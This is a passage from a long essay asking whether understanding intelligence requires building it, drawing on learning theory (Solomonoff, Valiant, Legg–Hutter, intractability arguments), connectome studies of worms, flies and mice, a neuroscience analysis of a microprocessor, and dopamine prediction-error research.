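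Turing's work counts strongly against the claim that understanding intelligence requires trying to create it. He was trying to answer a question in logic, not build a mind, and he did so by studying how a person calculates. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that Turing explained how people follow rules, but that much of intelligence lies in finding rules worth following.

### Prediction, and a measure of intelligence

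Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, worked on how to find the rule behind a series of observations. In papers from the early 1960s, he proposed considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving each a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. This weight is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so short programs count for much more than long ones.

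Suppose the data are 01010101. A 12-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. The first is 8 bits shorter, so it has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the second. If these were the only candidates, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 256/257, or 99.6 per cent. If the next digit turned out to be 1, that would rule out the first program, and the second would have all the weight.

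Solomonoff later proved that this method predicts very well. If a computable process generates the data, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, added up over an endless sequence, have an expected total of at most 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 350. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. But nobody can run the method exactly, because some programs run for a very long time without printing anything and, as Turing showed, there is no general way to tell which of them ever will.

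In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. They had collected dozens of definitions, and summed them up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate.

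Suppose there were only three environments, needing 2, 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them, and agent B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 1:

A: 0.8/4 + 0.4/8 + 0/32 = 0.25

B: 0.4/4 + 0.8/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.23

A comes out as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three, because A does better in the simplest one.

Nobody can compute the real measure, because finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that may never stop. An agent's score also depends on the choice of programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice can give almost any agent a score near the maximum, and give Hutter's own ideal agent a score near the minimum. The measure also ignores how long an agent takes to think, so needing a million years for each move would not lower an agent's score.

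The proofs behind both theories drew on Turing's work and probability theory rather than on lessons from trying to make a program intelligent. Solomonoff did want machines that could learn, and Legg went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, so a defender of the necessity claim could reasonably count both theories, historically, as products of attempts to create intelligence. But that argument rests on the theorists' motives, and a person can want to create intelligence without building anything.

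### How many examples a learner needs

Solomonoff's learner has unlimited time. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what a learner can do with a reasonable number of examples and a reasonable amount of computing. He required the learner only to be probably approximately correct, rather than certain or exactly right.

Imagine someone learning which mushrooms are poisonous. There are 20 features a mushroom might have, such as white gills or a ring on the stem, and a mushroom is poisonous if it has any feature on an unknown list. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. The learner starts with a list of all 20 features and crosses off every feature of each mushroom that turns out to be safe. The remaining list always fits the examples so far.

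How many mushrooms does the learner need to see? Call a list bad if it misclassifies more than 5 per cent of mushrooms. A bad list has less than a 95 per cent chance of getting any one random mushroom right, so its chance of surviving *m* mushrooms is below 0.95^*m*, which is less than e^(−0.05*m*). The chance that any of the million lists is bad and still survives is then below

2²⁰ × e^(−0.05*m*)

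To make this at most 1 per cent, the learner needs

*m* ≥ (ln 2²⁰ + ln 100) / 0.05 = (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 370

About 370 mushrooms are enough to be 99 per cent sure of getting a list that is right at least 95 per cent of the time. With 40 features there would be about a trillion possible lists, but about 650 mushrooms would still be enough.

The result holds for children as well as computers. It gives explanatory understanding, since anyone who knows it can predict how the number of examples needed changes with the number of possible rules. It assumes that one of the possible rules is correct and that the learner's examples come from the same mix of mushrooms it will meet later.

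Computing time can be a bigger obstacle to learning than a shortage of examples. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant proved that for some families of fairly simple rules, a fast learning method would also break widely used encryption. A learner could therefore have plenty of examples and still be unable to find the rule that fits them in a realistic time.

### Why capable agents need a model of their world

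Valiant's learner only sorts things into classes. An agent also has to act, and researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs an internal model of the world to do that well. Brooks, who built insect-like robots, thought it usually doesn't. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970, that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Their theorem proves much less, because even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a model under it.

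Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state, choose between at least two actions and get from any state to any other. Each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. The agent accepts goals such as "reach A, then B" or "do either this or that". On goals with up to *n* steps, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

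Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, after which the door closes again. An observer who doesn't know this figure can ask the robot to press the button 100 times and make the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot has to show by its first move which goal it has chosen. If *k* is 50, a capable robot aims for more than 50, and if *k* is 90, it aims for at most 90. It changes its choice when *k* is close to 70, so the observer can learn the probability from the robot's choices alone.

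For an outcome with true probability *p*, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *p* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, that is about 0.07, and with goals of 10,001 steps it is about 0.007. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about the effects of its actions, however its makers designed or trained it.

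Brooks was right about agents that pursue only goals their very next action will achieve or miss. Richens and colleagues also proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They tested the method on agents they had trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, roughly in line with the formula.

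The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could work out the probabilities from what the agent does. Richens and colleagues are clear that this doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also contain a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that other researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. The theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that the agent sees everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

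The theorem answers the question without using any facts about AI systems, and its proof would apply equally to a crow that met the assumptions. But building AI systems helped to raise the question. It became pressing because engineers had built agents that did well without an explicit model, and some of these seemed to have learned one anyway.

### Networks that could memorise nonsense

In 2016 and 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Ben Recht and their colleagues published an experiment that posed a serious problem for learning theory. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on a standard set of 50,000 photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and lorries. The network learned to label every training photograph correctly, and got about 86 per cent of new ones right.

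Then the team replaced the labels with random ones, so that one frog might be labelled a ship and the next a lorry. The same network, trained the same way, again learned every label. Because the labels followed no pattern, it must have memorised the individual pictures, and it did no better than guessing on new photographs.

Valiant's bound shows why this was a problem. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are about 2^(53 million) possible networks. Rearranging the formula to find the error that 50,000 examples can guarantee gives

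(ln 2^(53 million) + ln 100) / 50,000 ≈ 730

An error rate can't be higher than 1, so this guarantee is true but uninformative. More refined bounds depend on how well a network could fit random labels on the same data, and the experiment showed that it could fit them perfectly, so those bounds were uninformative too. They didn't explain why a network that could have memorised the real photographs learned something useful about frogs instead.

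Part of the answer uses an idea close to Solomonoff's. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues had proved a version of the bound in which each rule has its own weight, so that what matters is how briefly someone can describe the rule the learner actually chose. Suppose the network trained on real labels can be squeezed into 20,000 bits, using a code fixed in advance. The guaranteed error is then

(20,000 × ln 2 + ln 100) / 50,000 ≈ 0.28

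That guarantee is loose but real. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels usually can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, the amount of information in the labels. The same formula then gives about 2.3, which guarantees nothing. So this bound can distinguish the two networks even though they have the same design.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied a related method to networks that recognised handwritten digits. They could guarantee an error of at most about 16 per cent, while the actual error was about 3 per cent. By 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had calculated meaningful bounds for language models with hundreds of millions of weights. The larger models were easier to compress, relative to their size, than the smaller ones.

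In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As a model gets bigger, its errors on new data first fall, then rise as it becomes just big enough to fit all its training data, and then fall again. Mathematicians have since proved that this happens in simple models, and worked out when fitting noisy data perfectly does little harm. Physicists had found similar curves in simple models around 1990, but few learning theorists noticed.

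Theorists still disagree about how much remains unexplained. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that a family of standard bounds must fail in some cases where networks do well. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than its reputation suggests, because older tools like the compression bound explain most of the supposed surprises. Wilson has a good case that the tools already existed, but researchers generally have to train a network before they can find out how far it compresses, so the bounds explain success afterwards rather than predicting it. The bounds also don't show what a network computes. Researchers have had to work that out separately, as they did for a small network trained on modular addition.

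The experiment supports the usefulness claim, since theorists had most of the mathematics by 1987 but hardly anyone used it this way until trained networks made the puzzle hard to ignore. It is weaker support for the necessity claim, because brains already posed the same puzzle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had pointed out that a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections while a person lives for only a few billion seconds, so brains, too, seem to have far more adjustable parts than examples to learn from. Networks made a controlled experiment possible, because researchers can train the same network once on real labels and once on scrambled ones, which they can't do with a brain.

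Some theorists now set aside how training works and study what a trained model can represent. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, explains one such approach, which treats a language model as an efficient way of assigning probabilities to texts. A distribution is easy to sample from if a program can efficiently turn random bits into texts with the right frequencies. The approach separates these distributions from those whose probabilities a program can also compute efficiently. The difference is large. For example, a program can easily turn a short secret key into a long string of digits that looks random, but nobody knows a fast way to predict the next digit without the key.

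### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

That difference matters for the theorem that van Rooij and colleagues use against makeism. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has perfect data about what people do in different situations. They argue that even she can't build a system that behaves like a person.

They call her problem AI-by-Learning. She receives a size limit *K* and as many examples of situations and human behaviours as she has time to collect, from a distribution *D*. She must find a program no longer than *K* whose behaviour *A*(*s*) in a situation *s* satisfies

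Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If a person might show 2 of 8 possible behaviours, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², 25.01 per cent would be enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success can't shrink too fast either.

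The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives example strings, each with a yes or no answer. They are promised that either a fast program of at most a given size gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must find out which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given a standard assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Intractable means that no method can solve the problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the strings.

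Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and run her method on it as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

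Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method, because it could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara proved impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will fail to match human behaviour even approximately, and will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly. They add that building separate abilities and joining them can't help, because a fast way of doing that would also solve the intractable problem.

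*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the second step is flawed. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any data that a fast program can generate, including the output of a code with a secret key. A method could learn human behaviour very well without being able to break codes. If the method has to work on all such data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every rule, which theorists had known since the 1980s.

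Guerzhoy supports this by arguing that the same proof would rule out things machines can already do. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so someone could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove that no machine can learn to label them. A neural network learned to do that well in 2012. The same argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

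A general problem can be intractable even when the cases people care about are easy. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A method that ignored its data and printed that program would solve the human case immediately. Engineers can't use this method, because nobody knows the program, but it means that the intractability comes from requiring one method to handle every possible distribution.

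Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour may contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include people's working, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the data leave out both the working and a secret key, no learner could succeed, but behaving like a human doesn't require guessing other people's secret keys. Guerzhoy argues only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved human behaviour unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have proved it learnable.

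Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also points out that evolution, a physical process on Earth, produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, either our existence is an enormous fluke or the standard assumption about intractable problems is wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, but it counts against the broader claim that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable by any means.

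Van Rooij comes closest to answering Guerzhoy's objection with a point that Guerzhoy draws from both the paper and a social media post. The proof allows only data that a fast program can generate, not completely arbitrary data. This restriction is weak, because fast programs can generate gibberish and coded messages as easily as conversation. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest later restated the theorem without addressing the objection, and wrote that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They allow in a footnote that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

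That exception now has to cover AI systems that, by 2026, hold long conversations on almost any subject, complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The theorem's standard is only to do slightly better than chance, and chatbots far exceed it. Almost no random string of text would tell someone how to boil an egg, yet chatbots nearly always give a suitable answer when asked.

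Intractability is about what happens as situations become longer and longer. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore reply that no finite number of tests can refute it, but for the same reason it can't support a forecast about the next few decades. They also expect AI systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations, which may well be true. But the formal standard weights situations by how often they come up, so a system can easily meet it while failing in a vast number of situations that nobody will ever encounter.

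The other argument for calling AI systems decoys is that a match in behaviour can't identify the mechanism, and this argument doesn't depend on the theorem. But anyone who wants to prove that human behaviour is hard or easy to learn will first have to describe its structure precisely. Mathematicians can work out what follows from such a description, but the description has to come from studying people.

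## What studies of brains and behaviour can show without building a mind

Like the wheat that Lawes and Gilbert studied, brains are working specimens that nobody had to build. Researchers who want to understand intelligence can watch how people and animals behave, record from their neurons, and see what changes when part of a brain is missing. They have learned a great deal about memory from studying brains with missing parts.

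In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison, who was 27, had fewer seizures afterwards but could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still repeat a short list of digits and that his IQ score was above average. She also asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which most people find hard at first. He got much better at it over three days, though he never remembered having tried it before.

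So learning a skill and remembering an event must depend on at least partly different systems in the brain. This is explanatory understanding because it lets us predict what another patient with the same damage will and won't be able to learn. Researchers had trouble reproducing the effect in monkeys until they realised that monkeys could learn their tasks as habits. Monkeys with similar damage did badly when they had to recognise an object they had seen only once.

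Nobody had to build a memory to find this out. Milner learned which tissue Molaison needed, but not how it stores a memory. Researchers have to look at neurons and their connections to learn that.

### Wiring diagrams of a worm, a fly and a piece of mouse

A neuron fires when its voltage rises far enough, and the resulting pulse, called a spike, affects other neurons across junctions called synapses. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others less likely. A wiring diagram, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which.

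Researchers in Cambridge published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, as MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* recounts. The diagram had gaps, which later researchers worked to fill. It has helped explain several of the worm's reflexes, but it still doesn't allow anyone to predict everything a worm will do.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded over the next 30 seconds. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs, and found reliable responses in 1,310. Then they simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram.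 Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the same average response.

Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of signalling matched the diagram better, though still not well. So even a complete diagram may not be enough to explain a brain. But this gives little support to the claim that understanding intelligence requires trying to create it, because Randi and colleagues found the missing signals by experimenting on worms, and anyone trying to build an artificial worm would need the same measurements.

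Researchers have done better with part of the fruit fly's brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, using electron microscope images of thin slices from a single female fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the wiring of the same brain to simulate about 127,000 neurons, all following the same simple rule:

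1. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts.
2. A spike from a connected neuron pushes the voltage up or down, and the push is bigger if there are more synapses between the two.
3. The voltage then drifts back towards −52.
4. If it reaches −45 first, the neuron fires.

Shiu and colleagues didn't train the model to do anything. They chose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse, and took the other settings from earlier research.

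A hungry fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs.

They also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in or near the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the 95 types that were predicted not to. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent, but someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92. The 10 correct results among the 11 positive predictions are more impressive. Outside this experiment, 84 per cent of the predictions they could test were correct.

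One of those predictions was surprising because other researchers had suggested that certain taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, attract flies to it. In the model, these neurons instead inhibited feeding. They stopped a fly from reaching for weak sugar but not strong sugar, while neurons that detect bitterness stopped both. Living flies behaved the same way.

The model did badly with neurons that inhibit others. Every simulated neuron was silent until something excited it, so there was often no activity to inhibit. The model also failed to show the importance of a type of neuron called Usnea, which probably relies on chemical signals that synapse counts don't capture.

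Shiu and colleagues were testing what a wiring diagram could explain, with a model that had no body and couldn't learn. The model is closer to a partial rebuilding, like the vesicles of 1974, though a defender of the necessity claim could try to count it as an attempt to create intelligence, since the participant in the 2014 thread had included emulating brains among the ways of trying. Much of the feeding circuit was already known. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes how researchers had traced it from taste neurons to motor neurons, then switched individual neurons on and off in living flies. Switching on any neuron in the pathway made the fly extend its proboscis.

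Since then, researchers have mapped the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) used a map of about 160,000 neurons to examine whether a single central pathway controls what a fly does, and concluded that control is spread out. The neurons that move a body part get their strongest input mostly from sense organs in the same part, and longer connections coordinate these local loops. Brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these loops, but the fly can act without those regions.

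Bates and colleagues compare this arrangement with engineered control systems. Brooks had argued for something like it in the 1980s, based on his robots. The evidence from flies is still indirect, because Bates and colleagues calculated the influences from the wiring and didn't measure them.

In September 2026 a large consortium published the wiring of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and about 125 million connections. According to MRC LMB, this took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 516,000 times as many, so at the same rate it would take

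44 × 516,000 ≈ 23 million years of work

AI tools are reducing the labour, but Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, still consider modelling the human brain out of reach.

Progress on mammals has nevertheless been faster than some experts expected. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came fairly close. They recorded about 75,900 neurons in a piece of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched videos, then cut that piece into nearly 28,000 slices and mapped it. It contains 524 million synapses and more than 200,000 cells, among which they have separated 84,035 individual neurons.

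With both kinds of data from one animal, researchers found that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, even across different layers and visual areas. The map is still rough in places, since people had checked and corrected the output fibres of only 1,433 neurons. Artificial networks have also become useful for this work. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes one that researchers trained on the recordings from this mouse and then used to relate what its neurons do to their structure.

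### Neuroscience on a video-game chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to find out whether researchers with complete data on a brain would understand it. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to something engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours.

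An engineer explains such a chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds whole numbers contains simpler circuits that add single digits. Those contain logic gates, each with a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation the methods would reveal.

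They first disabled one transistor at a time by jamming it on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail. For another 200, two games failed, and for 186, only one did. Disabling any of the others made no difference. Transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add, and none is specialised for a game. But someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude from these results that a few of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

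The other methods also found patterns:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by how they connect | Several apparent types, including some that store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors that strongly "preferred" certain brightnesses | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
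| Checking whether pairs of transistors switch together | Very weak links between most pairs, as in brains | Large groups were strongly coordinated, for reasons the method couldn't give |
| Averaging activity across a region | Rhythms that looked much like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the accumulator's real influence on the registers |
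| Boiling all the activity down to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | What the chip does with the information it reads |

These methods are well known. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used a version of the second one to find neurons in cats that respond to edges, a discovery that later influenced the design of artificial neural networks. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every transistor on the chip, but none of the methods led to the engineer's explanation.

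Jonas and Kording agree that brains are noisier, slower and far more parallel than the chip, that a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution works very differently from a design team. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one kind of part, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter has access to all of it. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

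That reply is only partly convincing. Disabling any one of 44 per cent of the chip's transistors stopped everything, while people lose neurons all the time without noticing. Brains are also specialised in ways that make damage informative. A stroke can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to read. Starting a game was also a crude test, because it uses much of the chip at once. Milner learned so much from Molaison because she gave him tasks that differed in what he had to remember. Jonas and Kording themselves write that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

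Their experiment is good evidence that complete data and standard analysis aren't enough, but it doesn't show that researchers have to build a brain to understand one. In their view, better theories would have been the most obvious help. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. But somebody has to think of an adder first, and the people most likely to do so are those who want a machine that adds. So people who build machines have a role in brain science even if nobody ever builds a brain.

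### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known example of builders playing that role began with experiments on rats. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock was coming. He then paired the noise with a light before each shock. The rats learned very little about the light, even though a shock always followed it, apparently because they already expected the shock when they heard the noise. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in which an animal learns in proportion to its surprise, the difference between what it gets and what it expected.

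Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wanted to make machines that learn from experience, took up this work at the University of Massachusetts. Rescorla and Wagner's formula treats each trial as a single event, so it can't represent what happens from one moment to the next. Sutton and Barto needed a learner that could improve its predictions before the final result came in. Their solution was temporal-difference learning, the method that Stanford HAI mentions as a product of exchange between the two fields. At each moment the learner calculates a prediction error:

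δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V* is the total future reward the learner expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its earlier expectation by a fraction α of the error:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + αδ

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. On the first trial the learner expects nothing, so the light causes no error and the juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of the light then rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light causes an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 because the learner now associates it with juice, and the error from the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

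| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

By the tenth trial, nearly all of the error has moved from the juice to the light. If the juice then does not arrive, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.999, or about −1.

Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, recorded the activity of neurons that release the chemical dopamine in monkeys' brains. People with Parkinson's disease lose these cells and have trouble moving, so he expected the cells' activity to relate to movement. Instead, they fired when a monkey got unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at about the time the juice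 was due.

Read Montague and Peter Dayan, who knew Sutton and Barto's work, recognised the pattern. In 1997 they and Schultz published a paper proposing that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error. The theory went well beyond the recordings it was based on, implying that dopamine neurons should respond little to a signal that adds no new information, like Kamin's light. In 2001 Schultz's group confirmed this in monkeys. In 2013 another team taught rats that a sound meant sugar, then added a light that told them nothing new. Artificially activating the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived created a false prediction error, which made the rats learn about the light after all.

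Builders have also contributed to the theory more recently. Around 2017, AI researchers found that programs learned better if they predicted a range of possible rewards and not just the average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar. Some respond as if the predicted reward were large, and others as if it were small.

The theory has serious critics. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. The drops came without any signal and so should not have become more surprising, but the dopamine response to them grew with experience. The team proposed that dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the causes of an important event. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues reported that dopamine in mice learning a simple task acted more like a control for the speed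 of learning than like the error itself. In 2025 Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard responded to some of the evidence for the backward-looking theory by showing that the prediction-error theory could explain how mice respond when extra rewards make a signal less informative, as long as the model includes the time between trials. Such adjustments may well be right, but they make the theory harder to refute.

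Even if the critics turn out to be largely right, neuroscientists now know far more about dopamine than Schultz did when he was looking for signs of movement, and they used the formula to decide which experiments to do. But they might have learned as much without anyone trying to build learning machines. Kamin, Rescorla and Wagner already had the idea that animals learn from surprise, and Schultz had the recordings. Psychologists still needed a way to apply that idea from moment to moment, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to find one. Sutton and Barto's algorithm also takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and Montague and Dayan could use it without anyone having built an intelligent machine.

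Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that the study of minds and the making of machines have usually advanced through this kind of exchange since both fields took shape in the 1950s. He has spent twenty-five years writing programs that update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and comparing the results with people's judgements about causes, physical objects and other people's actions. He doubts that enlarging language models is the best way to understand the brain, but his own research depends on both programs and people, and he now uses language models as components in it. Some discoveries about the brain have not required a machine that could think. Milner needed only a patient, a pencil and a mirror to show that memory has separable parts, and the theory of dopamine came from work with rats and monkeys and an equation from people who wanted machines to learn.

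## What experiments on AI systems have taught about intelligence

Neuroscientists were using Sutton and Barto's equation long before any machine could hold a conversation. Now that some machines can, researchers can check directly whether they come to understand such a machine by building it, and whether they learn anything about minds in the process.

### Capable machines that nobody can explain

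The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop assumed that people would describe each feature of thought precisely and then make a machine reproduce it. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Wright says that nobody had to understand the human brain first. Trained networks now do much skilled intellectual work, including research mathematics, and their makers admit that they can't explain how. Velocity Eleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, doubted that anyone would ever fully interpret what happens inside these networks.

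Building AI systems without understanding how they work is not entirely unprecedented. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares the situation to steam engines, which people also ran without knowing the underlying mechanics. But Watt could say what every part of his engine was for, and nobody can do that for the weights of a large network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes such systems as "grown, not crafted". *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the book's website, adds that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

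Someone who still believes that successful builders must understand what they build could point out, correctly, that engineers understand the training procedure completely. This lets them predict some things. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast the final loss of its model GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't show which abilities a model will have. One test asked whether a bet had been wise, given the odds, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got bigger, but GPT-4 did very well. Engineers can forecast the average but are surprised by particular abilities, so they understand something about their product, though much less than they would if successful builders had to understand what they build.

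### Matching the visual cortex

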